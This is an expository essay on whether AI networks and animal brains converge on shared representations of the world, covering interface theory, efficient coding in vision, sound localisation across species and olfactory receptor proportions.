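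A universalist could instead imagine a model large enough to contain every Umwelt, including the bee's ultraviolet patterns, the tick's butyric acid and our own colours. The Umwelt hypothesis does not rule this out, but a model can contain an animal's representation without representing the world in the same way. In the earlier example of the four objects, the two-axis animal's activity perfectly predicted the one-axis animal's, but only the two-axis animal could tell ripe fruit from unripe. Similarly, someone could read the tick's cues off the all-inclusive model, but the tick would still arrange the world in her own way. She would have no use for the rest of the model, and would have to feed a much larger brain to hold it.

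Premises 2 to 4 therefore support the conclusion that no single representation is best for all systems with limited resources and their own tasks. This is weaker than the claim that no optimum exists even in the limit, but it covers every animal and network that researchers can study.

### Networks built around people

Bosch and colleagues explain the resemblance between networks and human brains by how people build networks. The training images mostly show human surroundings, framed by human photographers, and people named the categories that networks learn to recognise. Common architectures have features inspired by human vision, such as processing in stages and keeping neighbouring parts of an image together. Even when networks learn without labels, engineers tailor the method to produce representations that suit tasks people care about. Similarity between human brains and networks built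 this way tells us little about other systems.

The tests of similarity have a related bias. Chen and Bonner took their brain measurements from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of brain scans of people viewing photographs. Bosch and colleagues note that the photographs show relatively few kinds of scene, and that participants kept their eyes on the centre of each one. People normally look around, which may produce quite different brain activity.

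Such a bias is hard to detect by comparing networks with one another. Mahner and colleagues recalculated their universality scores with random subsets of 32 of the 162 networks, and the ranking of networks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.97. The ranking also stayed fairly similar when they left out whole families of networks (0.83) or switched to photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (0.81). These checks make it unlikely that a few unusual networks or pictures produced the result. They cannot reveal a bias that all the networks share, because every subset still consists of networks that learned mainly from pictures of human surroundings.

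One of Chen and Bonner's results is harder to explain in this way. Some of their networks were trained on tasks that people rarely face, such as working out how far an image had been rotated or reordering its shuffled pieces, yet they still shared brain-like dimensions with networks that classify objects. If goals were a strong constraint, we would expect less overlap. The training images may have mattered more than the goals, since all the networks learned from photographs that people had taken.

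Bosch and colleagues propose looking for alignment clusters, groups of systems whose representations are similar because they developed under similar constraints. Human brains and current image networks might form one cluster. Mice might form another with networks that learn from what mice see and do, and researchers could measure how far the two overlap. A cluster could also contain smaller ones, if people's representations differ with culture, language or personal history. To find the boundaries, researchers would need to compare a wider range of systems than they usually do, including networks with bodies and networks that learn from smells or echoes.

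Finding clusters would not settle the dispute. Bosch and colleagues illustrate this with simulated systems whose representations change over time, drawing the same data twice. In one drawing, a single cluster has reached the right representation and every system outside it has fallen short. In the other, there are several clusters, each suited to its own constraints. To choose between these readings, researchers would need to know whether the systems outside the human cluster perform their own tasks well, and whether greater capacity brings them closer to that cluster.

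### A prediction that could fail

The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to refute because any two systems have both similarities and differences. A supporter can cite the similarities when the systems' representations align and the differences when they do not.

Mahner and colleagues found that neither architecture, objective nor training data alone accounted for universality across their collection of networks. This seems at first to count against the hypothesis, since these are the constraints it specifies for networks. A supporter could answer that the networks all had a human-centred background, so their differences were too small to matter. That may be true, but the study did not vary that background, and supporters could give the same answer to almost any result. A better reply is that the hypothesis is about particular pairs of networks, while the universality score averages over the whole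 collection.

A fair test would measure how much two systems' constraints overlap before measuring how closely their representations align. Let $C_{ij}$ be the overlap between systems $i$ and $j$, and let $A_{ij}$ be their alignment. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that $A_{ij}$ rises with $C_{ij}$ even among equally capable systems. Strong universality predicts that $A_{ij}$ depends less on $C_{ij}$ as both systems become more capable.

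Researchers could test this by training networks on the same images but different sets of tasks. One set might include naming objects, reading facial expressions and judging what a hand can pick up. The other might include locating flowers, holding a course in flight and recognising the entrance to a nest. The images must be the same because, even under the capped version of universality, systems with different inputs can differ. Both sets of tasks would also have to be large, since Huh and colleagues make no claim about special-purpose systems. Researchers would then enlarge the networks and add tasks, while keeping the two sets separate. The table gives hypothetical nearest-neighbour scores under each view.

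| Networks compared | Small networks | Large networks, if universality is right | Large networks, if the Umwelt hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set of tasks | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Different sets of tasks | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

A score near 0.40 in the bottom row would count heavily against the Umwelt hypothesis if the researchers had decided beforehand how much the two sets of tasks overlap. Otherwise, a supporter could conclude afterwards that flowers and faces make similar demands on vision. The researchers could also create sets that share a quarter, half or three quarters of their tasks. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that alignment would rise with each increase in overlap.

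A score near 0.12 would show that goals still shape representations in large networks, but the difference might not be adaptive. To test whether it is, researchers could freeze each network's representation and train a small new output stage on the other network's tasks. If the difference is adaptive, each representation should work best for the tasks its network was originally trained on.

### What a world model is for

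Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of a world model, a system's internal description of its surroundings. A realist thinks the world has a structure that does not depend on who represents it, and that a good model captures this structure. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that scientific theories are getting closer to the truth. If theories converge because they describe the same world, networks might converge for the same reason. But Huh and colleagues allow that the platonic reality in their hypothesis might be only the probabilities with which observations occur together, without any deeper state of the world behind them.

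Pragmatists, in the tradition of the philosophers William James and John Dewey, judge a model by what it allows someone to do. Bosch and colleagues lean toward this view. They hold that cognitive systems develop representations that serve their need to act within the limits of their bodies and surroundings, rather than aiming to represent the world faithfully.

A realist can object that the tick has a poor model of mammals, since she cannot tell blood from warm water, and a pragmatist can reply that she has never needed to. But her cues work only because butyric acid does come from mammals, so even a very useful representation has to be accurate about something.

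Neither realism nor pragmatism settles whether representations converge. A realist can accept many different representations of one world, since a road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be accurate and have little in common. A pragmatist can accept convergence if the same representation turns out to be useful to everyone.

### The public debate of August 2025

Researchers debated the question at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) on 13 August 2025. Evelina Fedorenko of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University moderated. The proponents of universality were Mick Bonner, Eghbal Hosseini and Brian Cheung, whose studies supply much of the evidence for it. The critics were Jenelle Feather, Alex Williams and Tal Golan. Not all the critics had found only differences, since Williams had worked with Khosla on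 the study that found non-arbitrary units in the first layer of a network.

Some researchers rank networks by how well they predict brain activity, hoping to learn which architecture, objective or training data makes a network brain-like. The abstract for CCN's *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025) describes a version of universality in which networks share with humans only what they also share with one another. If that is right, the organisers wrote, "model comparison is futile". Every good network would contain the brain-like features, and a network's own peculiarities would reveal nothing about the brain. The organisers asked the speakers whether features that networks do not share must also be absent from the brain, and what experiments could settle this.

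Chen and Bonner found few dimensions that the brain shared with only a handful of their networks, even after correcting for how reliable the scans were. This gives some support to the pessimistic answer. But they looked in standard image networks, where Bosch and colleagues would least expect to find such dimensions. The brain may have features that only a network with unusual constraints would develop. Bosch and colleagues still think comparing models is worthwhile because it can show which constraints bring a network closer to a human brain and which bring it closer to a mouse's.

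Model comparison could also remain useful if universality is true. Researchers could compare trained networks with untrained ones, or compare networks that learned from different worlds, to find out what produces the shared features.

The next day, Cheung, Dong and colleagues (2025) invited participants to take one of two sides in *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*. Blue Teams were to find or build large groups of very different networks that aligned, and Red Teams were to find differences among networks similar enough to be expected to align. Both could succeed, because some diverse networks can align while some similar ones differ. The organisers acknowledged that researchers had little consensus on how to measure similarity, so a team's success could depend partly on the measure it chose.

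## Whether selection for usefulness also produces accuracy

If an animal has to perceive the world accurately in order to act well, natural selection should push very different animals towards the same picture of it. Many vision scientists think selection has made human perception accurate, but they expect less accuracy in simpler animals. David Marr, a founder of the computational study of vision, thought a frog detects only small, dark, moving spots of about the right size, while human vision works out the real surfaces in a scene. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash question whether humans are an exception.

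"The Interface Theory of Perception" compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a text file may be blue and sit in a corner of the screen, but the file itself has no colour, and the icon is useful partly because it hides the circuitry. Male jewel beetles, for example, look for the glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases of females. When people threw away beer bottles with the same look, the males swarmed over the bottles and ignored the females. This shows that a crude cue can be enough in the surroundings where it evolved, but not that accuracy is a disadvantage, since a beetle that could tell a female from a bottle would leave more offspring.

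Hoffman and colleagues make a stronger claim, based on simulated competitions between ways of perceiving. They report that accurate perception survived only when the payoff rose or fell steadily with the true quantity. Many payoffs do not follow this pattern. For example, both too little and too much water kill an animal. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that payoffs also depend on the animal, its current state and what it is doing. The same pool can therefore be valuable to one animal and useless to another.

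### One bit and two payoffs

A hypothetical example shows how selection for usefulness can favor a less accurate percept. A patch of ground holds from 1 to 8 units of some resource, each amount equally likely, and the payoffs for those amounts are 1, 2, 4, 6, 6, 4, 2 and 1. An animal chooses between two patches, but its percept has only one bit, so it can sort the amounts into only two groups. It picks the patch whose group has the higher average payoff, or picks at random if the averages are equal.

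An animal with a low/high code separates 1–4 from 5–8. Both groups have an average payoff of 3.25, so the percept is no help and the animal earns 3.25. Another animal separates 3–6 from the rest, which gives averages of 5 and 1.5. At least one of the two patches falls in the better group three times out of four, so this animal earns

$$0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 1.5 = 4.125$$

It cannot tell a nearly empty patch from an overfull one, but it does better than the animal that can.

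If the payoff instead equals the quantity, the first animal's low and high groups average 2.5 and 6.5, and it earns 5.5. Both of the second animal's groups average 4.5, so its percept is now useless and it earns 4.5. The last column below gives the earnings of an animal that meets the two payoffs equally often and knows which one applies.

| Groups | Middle amounts pay best | Payoff equals quantity | Equal mix |
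|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 3.25 | 5.50 | 4.38 |
| 3–6 and the rest | 4.13 | 4.50 | 4.31 |
| 1–3 and 4–8 | 3.59 | 5.44 | 4.52 |

Of all the ways to sort eight amounts into two groups, the one in the bottom row does best on the equal mix, tied with its mirror image. Like the low/high code, it preserves order, because every amount in one group is larger than every amount in the other. But the result depends on how often each payoff applies, and the 3–6 code is best again if the payoff equals the quantity in only one choice out of ten.

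### What the theorem proves

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, offer a general proof in place of simulations. They assume a set of world states $w$ with known probabilities, a payoff $f(w)$ for each state, and a fixed way in which states produce percepts $x$. Two strategies then compete. "Truth" finds the single most probable state behind each percept and goes by that state's payoff. "Fitness-only" goes by the average payoff over all the states that might lie behind the percept:

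$$F(x) = \sum_w f(w)\,P(w \mid x)$$

In their example, three foods have payoffs of 20, 4 and 3. The food worth 20 makes up one seventh of what the animal meets, and the other two make up three sevenths each. The food worth 4 produces percept A three times out of four and percept B otherwise. The other two foods produce B three times out of four and A otherwise. A most probably comes from the food worth 4 and B from the food worth 3, so Truth always chooses A. But B has a one-in-five chance of coming from the food worth 20, which raises its average payoff to 6.6, compared with 5 for A. Fitness-only therefore chooses B and does better.

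Fitness-only picks the percept with the highest average payoff by definition, so Truth's first choice can equal it but never beat it. The theorem adds that, over all possible payoffs and probabilities, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of percepts. With 11 percepts this is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. The bound comes from counting the ways in which the two strategies' favourite percepts can pair up, as if payoffs and probabilities had nothing to do with each other. If similar states have similar payoffs, as they often do in nature, the most probable state is a good guide to the average, and the two strategies should agree more often than the count implies.

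A larger limitation is that both strategies use the same senses, so the theorem compares two ways of using a percept and does not show which percepts evolve. The fitness-only strategy also requires correct probabilities for the states of the world, which is a demanding kind of accuracy. The losing strategy acts on its single best guess about the world and ignores the alternatives. Hoffman concludes from the theorem that space, time and shape are the wrong terms for describing objective reality, but the proof does not support this because it allows the world to have almost any structure, including a spatial one.

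### One perceptual system for many goals

The main reply to interface theory is that animals have many goals and cannot rebuild their senses for each one. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, give the example of a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools but finds the best food in fresh water. If the frog perceives only whether a pool is good for laying eggs, it cannot tell fresh water from very salty water when it looks for food.

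Berke and colleagues tested the idea by adapting the simulations that had supported interface theory. Each simulated animal had a code that determined whether it saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as red or green. A code counted as accurate if it preserved the order of the amounts, which only about 1 per cent of the possible codes do. In each generation, 1,000 animals made 100 choices, and those with higher total payoffs left more offspring, whose codes occasionally mutated. An animal always knew the current payoffs, but its code stayed the same whatever the task. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks.

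With one task, an accurate code became the most common in 8 per cent of simulations. This rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. The variety of tasks also mattered. In a second set of simulations with two tasks, an accurate code became the most common every time when the payoffs overlapped by about a tenth, and 91 per cent of the time when they overlapped by about half. When the tasks were almost identical, 90 per cent of simulations produced an inaccurate code.

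These results are compatible with the theorem. The simulated animals chose the colour with the higher expected payoff, so they were all using something close to the Fitness-only strategy. Evolution acted on the code that this strategy relied on.

The accuracy that evolved was modest, because representing 11 amounts with two colours loses most of the detail. It also depended on neighbouring amounts having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues expect that selection would not favour any particular code if payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next, because perceiving the amount would then be of little use.

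Singh and Prakash, in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, accept that animals have many goals but reject the conclusion that this favors accuracy. They expect evolution to settle on several representations, each for a group of similar goals. They think perception is broadly useful because it is tuned to many payoffs, not to the truth. In the two-patch example, an animal that could switch between the best code for each payoff would earn 4.81 on the equal mix, compared with 4.52 for the best fixed code. Switching is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the payoff by less than about 0.3 per choice.

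Berke and colleagues answer that human perception doesn't seem to switch in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, which suggests that what people know and want has little effect on how things look. They acknowledge that this view is controversial and that their argument depends on it. They also allow that interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

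### What a distinction costs

Even with a fixed code and many goals, an animal has to pay for each distinction it makes. An interface can save time and energy by cutting the information an animal needs, as Mark (2010) argued with Marion and Hoffman. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes this trade-off by asking for the cheapest code at a given cost of error:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(x \mid w)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(w,x)] \le D} I(W;X)$$

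Here $d(w,x)$ is the penalty for having percept $x$ when the world is in state $w$, and $D$ is the average penalty the animal can tolerate. $I(W;X)$ is the number of bits the percept carries about the world. The theory does not specify which errors have large penalties, so the same mathematics can yield an accurate code or an interface.

The table gives the lowest average squared error a code can achieve in predicting the payoff when it sorts the eight amounts from the earlier example into one, two, four or eight groups.

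| Bits | Middle amounts pay best | Payoff equals quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.69 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

When middle amounts have the highest payoff, 1 and 8 have the same payoff, as do 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Two bits are enough to identify the payoff, so an animal that used a third would gain nothing. When the payoff equals the quantity, the third bit removes the remaining error.

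Perceiving a more detailed environment does not necessarily require more bits. If the resource came in 16 amounts half a unit apart, an animal that had to distinguish them all would need a fourth bit. But an animal that could tolerate the error of a one-bit code could still use one bit, and its error would rise only from 1.25 to 1.31.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves which distinctions a fixed code needs when it serves many tasks. The preprint defines the distance between two states as the average squared difference between their payoffs:

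$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big]$$

The average covers the animal's tasks and gives more weight to common or important ones. A code allows perfect prediction of every payoff exactly when it merges only states at distance zero. If there are too few percepts for that, the best code merges the states that are least harmful to confuse. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions a perfect code needs but never reduce it.

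Interface theory and the many-goals reply both fit this account. With one task, states that have equal payoffs can share a percept without reducing the payoff. With many tasks, fewer states have equal payoffs in all of them. But the number of tasks isn't decisive, because a single task in which payoff equals quantity gives all eight amounts different payoffs.

Evolution may not find the best code even when it exists. Dalla Riva simulated 11 states with 11 available percepts and six families of tasks. The share of agents that kept every state separate reached about 65 per cent in the family that separated the states most clearly and about 15 per cent in the next. It stayed near zero in the other four, where confusing the closest states did so little harm that selection was too weak to offset mutation.

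### What a percept is about

A percept's accuracy also depends on what it represents. The 3–6 code is a poor guide to quantity but a fairly good guide to which patches are beneficial. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) brings to machine learning a long philosophical debate about what internal states represent.

A simple theory holds that a brain state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that if a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, the theory gives no reason to call this a mistake, because the state could represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tied what a state represents to its function. On this approach, the jewel beetle's response has the function of finding females because that is how it helped the beetle's ancestors reproduce, so a response to a bottle is an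 error.

Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes, is a problem for theories of representation that rely on evolutionary history. His brain works exactly like the original person's, but its states have no such history. Nicholas Shea answers that functions can also come from learning and feedback, so Swampman's states would come to represent things as he interacted with the world. On this view, trained networks could also have representations in the philosophical sense.

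Landau and Keren conclude that similarity scores cannot establish what a network represents. Two networks may arrange the same images in similar ways, but this does not show which features of the world their activity stands for, or what would count as an error. They think the evidence for convergence fits a weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to examine how later parts of a network use this activity and how that helps the network perform particular tasks. The objection does not affect the scores themselves, or the modest version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which networks share only a statistical model of their observations.

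A function-based account also weakens the claim that useful perception hides the truth. If the function of the 3–6 code is to find patches with high payoffs, the code is often accurate about them, even though it is uninformative about quantity. Singh and Prakash would disagree, because they hold that selection only has to make an animal's perception slightly better tuned to payoffs than its competitors', so perception need not represent payoffs accurately either.

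### When more goals bring agreement

The many-goals reply resembles the contravariance principle, which holds that more tasks leave fewer workable representations. The two arguments coincide when one fixed representation must serve many tasks and different systems face similar tasks, as in the simulations with 2,000 tasks. Across 1,000 separately evolved populations, 82 per cent of the animals split the 11 amounts into two groups after the fifth or sixth lowest.

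However, all those populations drew their tasks from the same family. Two species with different tasks could both evolve codes that preserve order but put the boundary in different places, one near the bottom of the range and the other near the top. Dalla Riva makes a similar point about a bat and a primate in the same forest, whose different tasks require different distinctions. Both animals can be accurate about what they need to know without sharing a representation.

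Even identical tasks might not produce high similarity scores. Dalla Riva's theorem specifies which states a code must distinguish, but not how far apart their representations must be. Two animals could distinguish the same states but represent them at different relative distances, which would lower their RSA score.

Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge as they grow. On Berke and colleagues' account, however, extra capacity without extra tasks could make perception more specialised, because they expect pressure towards accuracy only while the tasks greatly outnumber the dimensions that an animal can perceive. An animal with dimensions to spare could devote each one to a particular task and have a separate interface for each task.

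## How one principle of efficient coding gives different codes

Two species can need different representations even if they have the same goal. Suppose both do best by sending as much information as possible through their nerves. If they live among different signals, or one has a larger head, they may need different codes to do so. The principle would then be universal but the representations would not, a position between those of Huh and colleagues and Bosch and colleagues.

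Efficient coding is the principle that sensory systems carry as much useful information as their limited resources allow. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed it around 1960. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) points out that the best code therefore depends on how often different stimuli occur in an animal's natural surroundings.

### What there is to save

Raw sensory signals are redundant. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so neighbouring receptors send mostly the same information. In *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, Atick (1992) reports that the receptors of the human eye collect more than five million bits per second, while studies of perception and reading speed suggest that later stages can process only 40 to 50.

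Atick uses written English to show how a code wastes capacity. With 26 letters and a space, each symbol could carry up to 4.76 bits, but it actually carries about 1.4. Some of the capacity is lost because writers use E far more often than Z, but most is lost because each letter is partly predictable from those before it, as H is after T. A sensory system can likewise waste capacity by rarely using some of its response levels, or by having several cells carry the same information.

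### The best response curve for one neuron

The simplest result concerns a single neuron that reports contrast, $c$, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than the average around it, as a share of that average. The neuron's response $o$ can lie anywhere from 0 to $o_{\max}$, but later cells can distinguish only a fixed number of levels within that range. If it uses level $i$ with probability $p_i$, and noise is negligible, each response carries on average

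$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. This is largest when all the levels are equally common.

Let $o = g(c)$ be the neuron's response curve, which rises with contrast. The contrasts in a narrow band of width $dc$ produce the responses in a band of width $do$, so the two bands have the same probability:

$$P(o)\,do = P(c)\,dc$$

Using all responses equally often means that $P(o) = 1/o_{\max}$. Putting this into the equation and adding up from the lowest possible contrast, −1, gives

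$$g(c) = o_{\max} \int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\,dc'$$

The integral is the cumulative distribution, the share of all contrasts that are no higher than $c$. A contrast higher than 70 per cent of those in the habitat should therefore produce 70 per cent of the maximum response. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common, so the neuron is most sensitive to differences between these contrasts.

In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) tested this on cells that receive signals from the light receptors in a fly's compound eye. He measured contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation and calculated their cumulative distribution. He then recorded how the cells responded when a steady light suddenly brightened or dimmed. According to Atick, the responses lay very close to the predicted curve.

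This is good evidence because Laughlin derived the shape of the curve from the scenery rather than from the cells. He still had to choose which scenery to scan and, like anyone who measures contrast, how large an area to average over. The result covers only one kind of cell in one kind of environment, so it does not show that the code would differ elsewhere.

### Four response levels in two habitats

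The equation predicts different codes for different habitats. For example, two flies might have neurons with only four response levels. In a misty habitat, where contrasts spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2, the best thresholds between levels are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. In a sunny habitat, where contrasts spread evenly from −1 to 1, they are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. With these thresholds, each fly uses its four levels equally often and gets 2 bits from each response.

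If the misty fly moves to the sunny habitat, 45 per cent of contrasts fall below −0.1 and another 45 per cent above 0.1, leaving 5 per cent for each of the two middle levels. Its neuron now carries

$$-2(0.45 \log_2 0.45) - 2(0.05 \log_2 0.05) \approx 1.47 \text{ bits}$$

The sunny fly does worse in the mist, because it never uses its top and bottom levels.

| Thresholds | Bits in the misty habitat | Bits in the sunny habitat |
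|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 2 | 1.47 |
| −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The two flies also differ in which stimuli they treat as alike. The misty fly responds differently to contrasts of 0.05 and 0.15 but gives 0.15 and 0.8 the same response. The sunny fly does the opposite. Both follow the same rule perfectly, so the difference does not come from an error in either code.

More levels would not make the two flies' codes converge. If the misty fly's neuron had 1,000 levels, spread over the contrasts in its own habitat, more than 80 per cent of the contrasts in the sunny habitat would still fall into the top or bottom level.

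### Colour in goldfish and monkeys

Atick applies the same reasoning to colour vision, where real species differ. The receptors loosely called red and green respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so their signals partly repeat each other. In one species of macaque, their sensitivities peak only about 30 nanometres apart, compared with about 90 in goldfish.

An animal can remove the repetition by sending the sum of the two signals, which gives brightness, and their difference, which gives colour. If the correlation between the receptors is $r$, the difference is $(1-r)/(1+r)$ times as strong as the sum. Atick used $r = 0.2$ for goldfish and 0.85 for primates, which makes the difference about two thirds as strong as the sum in goldfish but only 8 per cent as strong in primates.

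In goldfish, the sum and the difference of the red and green signals are both strong enough to travel separately. The equation gives one kind of cell that adds red and green and another that subtracts one from the other at every point in its field of view. Goldfish retinas contain cells of the second kind. In primates, a nerve fibre that carried only the difference would carry mostly noise. Atick therefore mixes the sum and the difference, which gives cells that are excited by one colour at the centre of their field and inhibited by the other in the surrounding ring. These resemble the most common colour cells in primate retinas.

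One equation thus gives two quite different codes, but the evidence is weaker than Laughlin's. There were few measurements of correlations in natural scenes, so Atick chose the values of $r$ for illustration. The mixing also depends on a requirement that no fibre should carry a very weak signal.

### Locating a sound with two ears

Hearing offers a better test across species because the main constraint, the size of the head, is easy to measure. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and the delay depends on the sound's direction. People use these delays to locate low tones straight ahead to within about 1° (Smith and Price, 2014, *Modelling of Human Low Frequency Sound Localization Acuity*). The largest possible delay is about 690 microseconds for a human head and 120 for a gerbil's.

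A given delay between the ears takes up more of a sound wave's cycle at higher frequencies. A 500-hertz tone repeats every 2,000 microseconds, so a gerbil's largest delay is 0.06 of a cycle. For a person hearing a 1,000-hertz tone, the largest delay is 0.69 of a cycle. A pure tone becomes ambiguous once delays can exceed half a cycle, because a lead of 0.69 of a cycle is indistinguishable from a lag of 0.31.

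Researchers have long disagreed about how the brain represents these delays. Lloyd Jeffress proposed an array of neurons that receive signals from both ears along paths of different lengths. Each neuron responds most when its two signals arrive together, which happens at one delay, called its best delay. In his model, the neurons' best delays cover the range that the head can produce, so the most active neuron indicates the direction. In recordings from small mammals, however, many neurons responded best to delays longer than the animal's head could produce, and they formed two opposed populations, one for each side. The brain could find the direction by comparing the two populations' activity.

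In 2004 Harper and McAlpine proposed that both arrangements follow from efficient coding. They took a population of model neurons and searched for the best delays that would represent the delays an animal actually hears as precisely as possible, given noise. The result depends on the slope of each neuron's response. As a simplified version, let a neuron's response to a delay of $\varphi$ cycles be

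$$r(\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \cos 2\pi(\varphi - b)\big]$$

where $b$ is its best delay in cycles. If a sound moves from straight ahead to a delay of 0.01 cycles, a neuron with $b = 0$ changes its response by only 0.001, because it is at the flat top of its curve. A neuron with $b = 0.25$ changes by 0.031, about thirty times as much. In a small head at low frequencies, all the delays lie close to zero, so the neurons do best with their peaks well to either side and their steep slopes in the middle. For a gerbil hearing 500 hertz, a quarter of a cycle is 500 microseconds, more than four times the longest delay that its head can produce.

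In a large head at high frequencies, the delays cover the whole cycle, so no single slope covers them all and the best delays should spread out evenly, much as Jeffress proposed. The model also predicts two arrangements absent from both older models. As frequency rises from the low range, a central group of neurons should appear with best delays near zero. At somewhat higher frequencies, this group should be replaced by two groups whose best delays lie within the range the head can produce.

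### What recordings from owls and mammals show

Barn owls fit the prediction of spread-out tuning. Their heads are small, but they use timing at several thousand hertz, and a full cycle at 5,000 hertz lasts only 200 microseconds. Researchers generally consider the anatomy and responses of the owl's auditory brain consistent with Jeffress's model. Gerbils also have small heads but use lower frequencies, and their neurons form the predicted opposed populations.

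Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, tested the model on recordings from five mammals. For each species, they multiplied frequency by the largest delay. The model predicts that when this product is below about 0.12 cycles, most best delays lie outside the range the head can produce.

| Species | Largest delay (microseconds) | Frequency limit (hertz) | Best delays outside the range, below the limit |
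|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 | 86% |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 | 82% |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 73% |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 73% |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 65% |

The prediction held in all five. In the larger three, the arrangement also changed with frequency in roughly the predicted order. Macaques, for example, had two outer groups below 200 hertz, a central group from 200 to 400, and two inner groups from 600 to 800. From about 1,000 hertz upwards, Harper and colleagues detected no departure from an even spread.

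The intermediate arrangements are the most interesting evidence because the model predicted them before anyone had reported them, but their statistical support is uneven and much weaker than that for the low-frequency result. Harper and colleagues looked for a dip around zero delay as the sign of two inner groups. In guinea pigs they found one in two frequency bands, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.026 from fewer than 30 neurons each, which is weak evidence when testing several bands. They took the lack of a significant dip at lower frequencies as consistent with a central group, but small samples can also hide a dip. The 1,280 macaque measurements came from only 248 neurons, so they were not all independent.

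Human data are less direct because researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so Harper and colleagues used the macaque as the nearest substitute. A human head should favour opposed populations below about 175 hertz and an even spread above about 725. Salminen, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *A common periodic representation of interaural time differences in mammalian cortex*, measured the magnetic fields that human brain activity produces and compared them with recordings from guinea pigs. They report that the two species share a periodic representation, despite the difference in head size. Magnetic measurements add up the activity of many neurons, so the species could look alike on this measure even if their single neurons have different best delays. Still, the finding suggests that some of the code does not depend on head size.

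Two other studies support the general approach but do not settle how delays are represented. Lüling, Siveke and colleagues (2011), in *Frequency-Invariant Representation of Interaural Time Differences in Mammals*, found that the properties of brainstem neurons roughly match those that would maximise information about delay. Cazettes, Fischer and Pena (2014), in *Spatial cue reliability drives frequency tuning in the barn Owl's midbrain*, found that an owl's code reflects how its head filters sound, as well as the size of its head. For each direction, one range of frequencies gives the most reliable timing, and neurons that prefer that direction respond best to that range.

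In *A unifying theory of ITD-based sound azimuth localization*, Benichoux, Stimberg and colleagues (2013) doubt that any existing theory explains both neural responses and behaviour. They argue that recordings count against Jeffress's model and that the main alternative uses the available information inefficiently. They propose that the brain estimates the most likely position from the combinations of cues that natural sounds produce. This would also give different codes in animals with different heads, so the disagreement is about which quantity the brain optimises.

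### How many receptors of each kind

In smell, researchers might be able to change an animal's surroundings and watch the code change. Each sensory neuron in a mammal's nose has one type of receptor, and some types are far more common than others. New neurons replace old ones every few weeks, so the proportions of the types can change during an animal's life.

Teşileanu, Cocco and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding*, worked out which proportions would carry the most information about odours. If the responses of different receptor types were uncorrelated, the information would be

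$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{K_a\, q_a}{\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

Here $K_a$ is the number of neurons of type $a$, $q_a$ is how much that type's response varies with natural odours, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the noise of a single neuron. Averaging over more neurons of one type reduces the noise, but each extra neuron helps less than the one before.

In a nose with two receptor types, A and B, $\sigma^2/q$ might be 100 for A and 400 for B in one habitat, and the reverse in another. The table gives the best division of the neurons in each habitat.

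| Total neurons | Habitat where A varies more | Habitat where B varies more |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 A, 0 B | 0 A, 300 B |
| 1,000 | 650 A, 350 B | 350 A, 650 B |
| 10,000 | 5,150 A, 4,850 B | 4,850 A, 5,150 B |

The habitat fully determines the proportions of receptor types in the smallest nose and hardly affects them in the largest. Teşileanu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 24 receptor types, where changing the odours had a large effect on a nose with 100 neurons and little effect on one with 40,000. The differences fade as capacity grows, but only in the proportions, since the model keeps the receptors themselves fixed. A defender of strong universality could cite this convergence, but it doesn't cover differences between species in the receptors they have.

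Real receptors also overlap in their responses, because each responds to many odours and each odour activates many receptors. A receptor type whose response is easy to predict from the others adds little information and should be rare, even if it is very active. More exposure to an odour can therefore raise, lower or leave unchanged the number of neurons that respond to it, depending on which other odours are present.

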